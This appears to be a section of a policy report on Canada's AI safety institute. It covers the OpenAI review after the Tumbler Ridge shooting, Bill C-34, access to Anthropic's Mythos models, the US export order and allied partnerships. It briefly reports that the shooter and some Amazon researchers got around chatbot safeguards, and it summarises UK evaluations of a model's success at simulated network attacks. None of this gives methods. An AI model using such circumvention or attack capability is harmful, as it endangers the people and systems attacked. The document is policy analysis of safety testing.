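Solomon had also described the review as a step before legislation, saying on 30 April that the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate" and that "hard cases make bad laws". But on 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, its digital safety bill, which covers chatbots. The bill would require technology companies to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police when users pose a risk to others, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026).

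This is close to the information CAISI had been trying to get by negotiation. The institute's difficulties may have persuaded ministers to put the duty in the bill, which would be a result of the review, but it is just as possible that ministers would have included it anyway.

### The Mother Jones investigation

On 24 September the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public description of what was in the shooter's two accounts, including evidence that she had got around ChatGPT's safeguards. Solomon's office said that he had not previously known about the specific conversations and that the Mother Jones article raised serious questions about OpenAI's response to warning signs (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*).

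More than five months after he announced that CAISI had all the protocols, the minister was learning important facts about the case from a magazine. A reasonable defence is that OpenAI had given the second account to the police, and a minister should be careful about reading evidence in a criminal investigation. But the episode suggests that the review was narrow, or that little of what CAISI learned about the conversations had reached his office.

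Mark Follman, who wrote the article, told CTV News that OpenAI had declined to answer any of his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. CAISI would do well to ask the company the same question, since the answer would show whether, in the months before the attack, the systems failed to detect the account or staff failed to respond properly once it was flagged.

The political response was mostly about law. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall (Brandon Sun, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026), though he may simply have meant Bill C-34. After a second Mother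 Jones article in November, Sharma repeated her call for stronger regulation (Brenna Owen, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, 2026).

### Expert help or a substitute for law

Most critics objected to voluntary promises in general and said little about CAISI's part in checking them. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called OpenAI's letter "cold comfort" and told reporters that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing them. He wanted national rules on when a company must contact the police.

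Taylor Owen, the McGill professor who later criticised AI for All, objected to using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves. "Regulation is needed to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it," he told Osman. He had already argued in a brief to ministers that a revised online harms law should cover chatbots (Owen and Hayes, 2026, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*).

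The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner wanted the government to be less reactive and to put a policy framework in place quickly, The Logic reported. Her party was willing to work on a bill, but not at the expense of free speech online.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot users to the police could harm privacy. He pointed out that few people would want Google to monitor their emails and report on them. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, rejected the comparison because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. She is right that a chatbot can encourage someone in a way that an email service can't. But that is a better argument for changing how chatbots respond than for sending more conversations to the police, so Geist's concern still stands.

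The government also had some reason to be cautious. Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree told The Logic that OpenAI was co-operating with the investigation and had been transparent about its practices, although many questions remained. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called the case "fundamentally a human error", since the software had flagged the account and people chose not to report it. A badly drafted law could push companies to report far too many users, and a minister needs technical advice to avoid that. Without CAISI, Solomon would probably have had to hire consultants or take OpenAI's word for how its systems work, since even deciding which documents to ask for takes some expertise.

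However, there is no public evidence that CAISI's expertise has yet produced any advice, and there is good evidence that the government used the institute as a substitute for legal powers. When Solomon said that Ottawa had to see OpenAI's information before regulating, OpenAI could still negotiate over what to provide. This gave the company some influence over when it would be regulated, at least until the government went ahead with its bill.

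Canada's failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act might not have prevented the problem. According to Global News, it would have required companies to monitor their platforms for safety concerns and misuse. OpenAI was already monitoring ChatGPT and had found the account, but it had no legal duty to tell the police.

Courts may get more information from OpenAI than CAISI has, because OpenAI can negotiate with CAISI over what to hand over but has much less room to do so with a judge. The British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence, and on 4 December The Logic reported that a US judge had ordered the release of ChatGPT records in the litigation over the shooting.

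Bill C-34 would strengthen Ottawa's position, though Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who had testified about CAISI in January, called it a good first step that depends heavily on the details, in rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). According to JURIST, the bill would require companies to disclose their criteria for calling the police. This falls short of the national threshold Eby wanted. Somebody would still have to check whether staff follow the criteria, and CAISI could help with that if the new regulator had the power to obtain case records. The regulator would take about 18 months to set up, according to Narcity's copy of the rdnewsnow story, so it would not have been ready until December 2027 even if Parliament had passed the bill the day it was introduced.

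## Access to frontier models without a leading lab at home

In the OpenAI review, CAISI was trying to get documents. On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which raised the question of whether any Canadian body could get access to a frontier model that the public couldn't use. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a select group of organizations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

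Evan Solomon met Anthropic executives on 14 April and said afterwards that Canada's institutions could withstand any threat from Mythos. He cited the capabilities of CAISI and of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency. But no Canadian department or company was on Anthropic's list, and Solomon would not say whether he had asked for access, as Osman and Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says*. He called the limited release "the responsible path", according to Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026).

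### What Britain found

By the day of that meeting, UK AISI had published its own tests of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given UK AISI early access to the model, according to *That Mythos moment*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

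The simulated network in UK AISI's test had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside the network, but it could not say whether the model would get past good defences.

Solomon's assurance depended on the question UK AISI had left open. He may have had better evidence, since Anthropic had just briefed him and allies can share findings in private. Good defences also help whatever tools an attacker uses. But he gave no test result to support his confidence, and nobody has reported that CAISI or the Cyber Centre had tried the model by then.

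In mid-May, UK AISI published results for a newer version of Claude Mythos. It completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete (Kumail Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, ARY News, 2026). Canada still had no reported access to the model.

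### Canada's access, and whose it was

On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Solomon said that the government had joined Project Glasswing and had access to Mythos "through the Canadian Cyber Security Centre", according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (Reevely and Osman, 2026) reported that Anthropic was expanding the program that day from about 50 participants to about 200. The new participants came from more than 15 countries, so Canada's inclusion is weak evidence of its influence.

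The news reports of the June announcement name the Cyber Centre but not the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), and CAISI's web page did not mention Mythos in July. CAISI staff may have worked with the Cyber Centre on the model without any announcement, but there is no public evidence that the institute ever had access.

Canada's purpose also differed from UK AISI's. Canada wanted to use Mythos to test its own systems, while UK AISI had tested Mythos itself to learn how dangerous it was and to tell the public. Solomon said in BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* that access would help cyber defenders understand vulnerabilities and "test systems responsibly".

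The Cyber Centre was the natural body to use the model this way, because it defends government networks and CAISI does not. But the choice left Canada without its own published assessment while the Bank of Canada was calling in banks and regulators to discuss the threat.

The eight-week delay mattered somewhat. In February, UK AISI had estimated that frontier models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's report *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the February rate, capabilities would grow by nearly a third in eight weeks. A body that joins that late can still do useful work, though it can't be the first to give warning.

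### The American restrictions

Ten days after Canada got access, the US government showed how easily it could take such access away. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a widely available model with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, a more powerful model for approved users. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

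The company shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. It said it could not reliably comply with the rule on foreign nationals, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them.

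The controls lasted 18 days. In late June, the US government let about 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 then returned worldwide, and Riehl (2026) reported its return for Canadians on 2 July in *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban*. Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organizations that Washington had approved, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

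Canadian users of Fable 5 therefore lost it for nearly three weeks, as users everywhere did. Public reports do not establish whether the order affected the Cyber Centre. It reportedly had access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. If the Cyber Centre had moved to Mythos 5 in the few days before the order, it would have lost that model and would not have been among the American organizations that got it back first.

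Even some analysts at the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). On 24 June, while the White House restrictions were in force, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged organizations across Canada to prepare for cyber risks from frontier AI, following a joint warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

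OpenAI limited the first release of its next model to the United States on 26 June. It planned to open that model series to the public on 9 July, according to AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026).

Prime Minister Mark Carney took the shutdown as a warning about overreliance on a few American providers. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but Canada would be wrong not to diversify (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). Diversifying would help Canadian businesses keep working if they lost a supplier. It would do less for a safety institute, which needs to examine the most capable models no matter who makes them.

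### How much a domestic lab matters

A government with a leading lab on its territory can regulate it, summon its executives and control its exports, while an institute in any other country has to ask for access. On this view, CAISI has little leverage, however good its staff are. The June order is strong evidence for this view, because the US government removed two models from the world market with one letter. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic had to cooperate with the US government on protocols for future models, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose restrictions, according to the German broadcaster DW.

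American testers also have formal agreements with developers. In May, US CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June set up a voluntary system in which developers offer their most capable models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Canada would at best be one of those partners, so it would get the models after the US government.

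UK AISI is a counterexample, because it has worked with Anthropic even though Britain has no more legal authority over the company than Canada has. It tested Mythos Preview early, and before Fable 5's launch it helped Anthropic look for ways around that model's safeguards. Britain is an imperfect comparison because Google DeepMind is based in London, but hosting a Google subsidiary gives the British government no leverage over one of Google's competitors.

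UK AISI could offer a good test because it had tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier systems. A developer accused of marketing hype for claiming its model is unusually dangerous has good reason to want that comparison from a respected outsider. The access promises made at Bletchley may also have helped.

Computing costs don't explain the difference. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at the network simulation. At an assumed price of US$20 per million tokens, ten attempts would cost up to US$20,000, which CAISI could easily afford. The greater expense is employing people who can build a realistic 32-step attack, keep it secret from developers and improve it when models start to beat it, which UK AISI's much larger budget covers.

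Canada could therefore gain more access to companies' models without a leading lab of its own, if CAISI built a test that developers valued. The joint tests in Farsi and Telugu are a possible start, since few testers can spot the failures that Canada's annotators found. But the US government can still block access for testers whose expertise developers value. Its June order covered every foreign national, including British and Canadian testers, despite UK AISI's work on Fable 5.

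Open-weight models avoid both problems because CAISI can test them without anyone's permission. The lack of a Canadian lab is therefore no excuse for not testing them. Testing open-weight models would not have helped in April, though, because Anthropic never published the weights of Mythos Preview.

Canada can also rely on its allies' results. In this case the most important ones, from the UK AISI evaluation, were free to read, and repeating the evaluation would have added little. But Canada could not use the public version to learn about its own networks or to get any details that UK AISI had held back.

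CAISI has been building more of these relationships. On 8 July it signed an agreement with South Korea's institute to exchange information on risks, methods and tools (Canada NewsWire, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). A memorandum with Australia also covers evaluations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. These partners can share the work of testing, but neither country is home to the companies whose models caused the trouble in June, so they face much the same problem as Canada.

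### Cohere and LawZero

Canada has more influence over Cohere than over any other developer, but Cohere's models are not at the frontier. The Toronto company sells AI tools to businesses such as the Royal Bank of Canada. It had raised a little more than US$900 million in total by mid-2025, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. But da Mota and Cass-Beggs had warned that a single new generation of general-purpose models may cost tens of billions. By testing Cohere's models, Canada would learn about products that its banks and public servants use, but little about the dangers of a model like Mythos.

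Cohere and CAISI have a research relationship. BetaKit reported in June 2025 that Cohere had signed a memorandum with the federal government and would work with CAISI on practical risks and on security safeguards for AI models. That memorandum may be separate from the August 2025 one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada classifies the relationship as "research and testing", but no public document shows that Cohere has promised CAISI early access or that CAISI has tested one of its models.

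Cohere's agreement with Britain is no firmer. The *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* says joint work "may include exploring research collaborations" with UK AISI.

A proper testing agreement with Cohere would still be worth having. CAISI could practise on a willing Canadian company, publish the results and show larger developers that it handles confidential material well. The government would need to let CAISI publish unfavourable findings about a company that Ottawa supports, which would make the results credible abroad.

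LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is a different kind of partner, which is trying to build a new form of AI, called Scientist AI, with reliability as a central feature. On 16 September, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in its work, according to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). That is up to six times CAISI's first budget, though Germany is paying part of it.

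LawZero could supply CAISI with researchers, ideas and perhaps tools for monitoring other AI systems. If Scientist AI works, CAISI could help check that it is as trustworthy as its makers hope. The investment aims to make AI safer by building a better system, which is a reasonable use of Canada's strengths. But LawZero has no say in who tests ChatGPT or Claude, so the investment does not directly improve CAISI's access to American companies' models.

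### The partnership with Britain

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security and recommitted CAISI and UK AISI to working together. Working with UK AISI is CAISI's most promising route to better access, because UK AISI already has the tests and relationships that CAISI lacks. The table compares the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) with the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* (May 2024).

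| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Will regularly exchange information | Will work on compatible standards and identify priorities for common international ones |
| Sensitive information | Not mentioned | Will improve sharing, including through Five Eyes channels |
| Protecting society | Intend to research it with the American institute | Will share lessons on domestic resilience |
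| Evaluation | Will create ways to share expertise | Will set up regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods |
| Joint evaluations | Not mentioned | Exploring "coordinated evaluation activities" |
| Staff | Will put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Exploring staff exchanges |
| Computing power | Will share resources, including UK AISI's priority access to a British research system | Not mentioned |

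The clause on sensitive information could matter most. UK AISI probably learns things about unreleased models that it can't publish, and a secure channel would let it warn Ottawa early. However, Five Eyes channels normally connect intelligence and security agencies, so the Cyber Centre may receive the warnings before CAISI does, and CAISI may not receive them at all.

The promise of regular exchanges on evaluation methods is firm, and the exchanges could spare CAISI years of trial and error in designing its own tests. The promise on standards is also firm, but it will help mainly in the long run, when the two countries want to recognize each other's security practices.

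In 2024 the Canadian and UK governments said they would put measures in place for staff exchanges, but more than two years later they were only exploring the idea. The new agreement builds on the old one, so the earlier promise may still stand, and some exchanges may have happened without publicity. Still, governments don't usually explore something that is already working well. This is a pity, because having a few Canadians work inside UK AISI for a year would be an inexpensive way to learn how to test frontier models.

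Coordinated evaluations are also only a possibility. They could range from running the same test separately to examining an unreleased model together, which would require the developer's consent. Neither text promises Canada access to any company's model or sets a deadline or budget for the work. The partnership was less than two months old in early December, so it was too soon to expect results.

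### Bargaining for access

Law professor Michael Geist wants Ottawa to raise access to frontier models in its trade talks with Washington. In *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat Canada Missed*, Geist (2026) argues that Canadian firms should face the same security requirements as American ones and should not be excluded because of their nationality. Failing that, he wants Canada to be first among allies to get access. His strongest argument is that the United States relies on Canada for shared intelligence and continental defence, so shutting Canada out would weaken both countries. His main demand covers firms, so CAISI would benefit only if negotiators also sought access for government testers.

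Others prefer a coalition of middle powers. At a meeting in Ottawa the day before the June order, one policy adviser said of Canada's bargaining position, "We don't have the right chips right now" (Riehl, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, 2026). Several countries together could offer developers a larger market and a single set of tests. Geist doubts this would be enough and warns that a middle-power approach could leave Canada "a middling power in AI".

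Solomon's proposal comes closest to providing the access that CAISI lacks. In September he said he had spoken with his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The article does not mention CAISI, but the institute would be an obvious source of Canadian testers. The United States belongs to the G7, so its support could give the board access that Canada can't get alone. Without that support, the board would depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation, and another order like the one in June could interrupt its tests.
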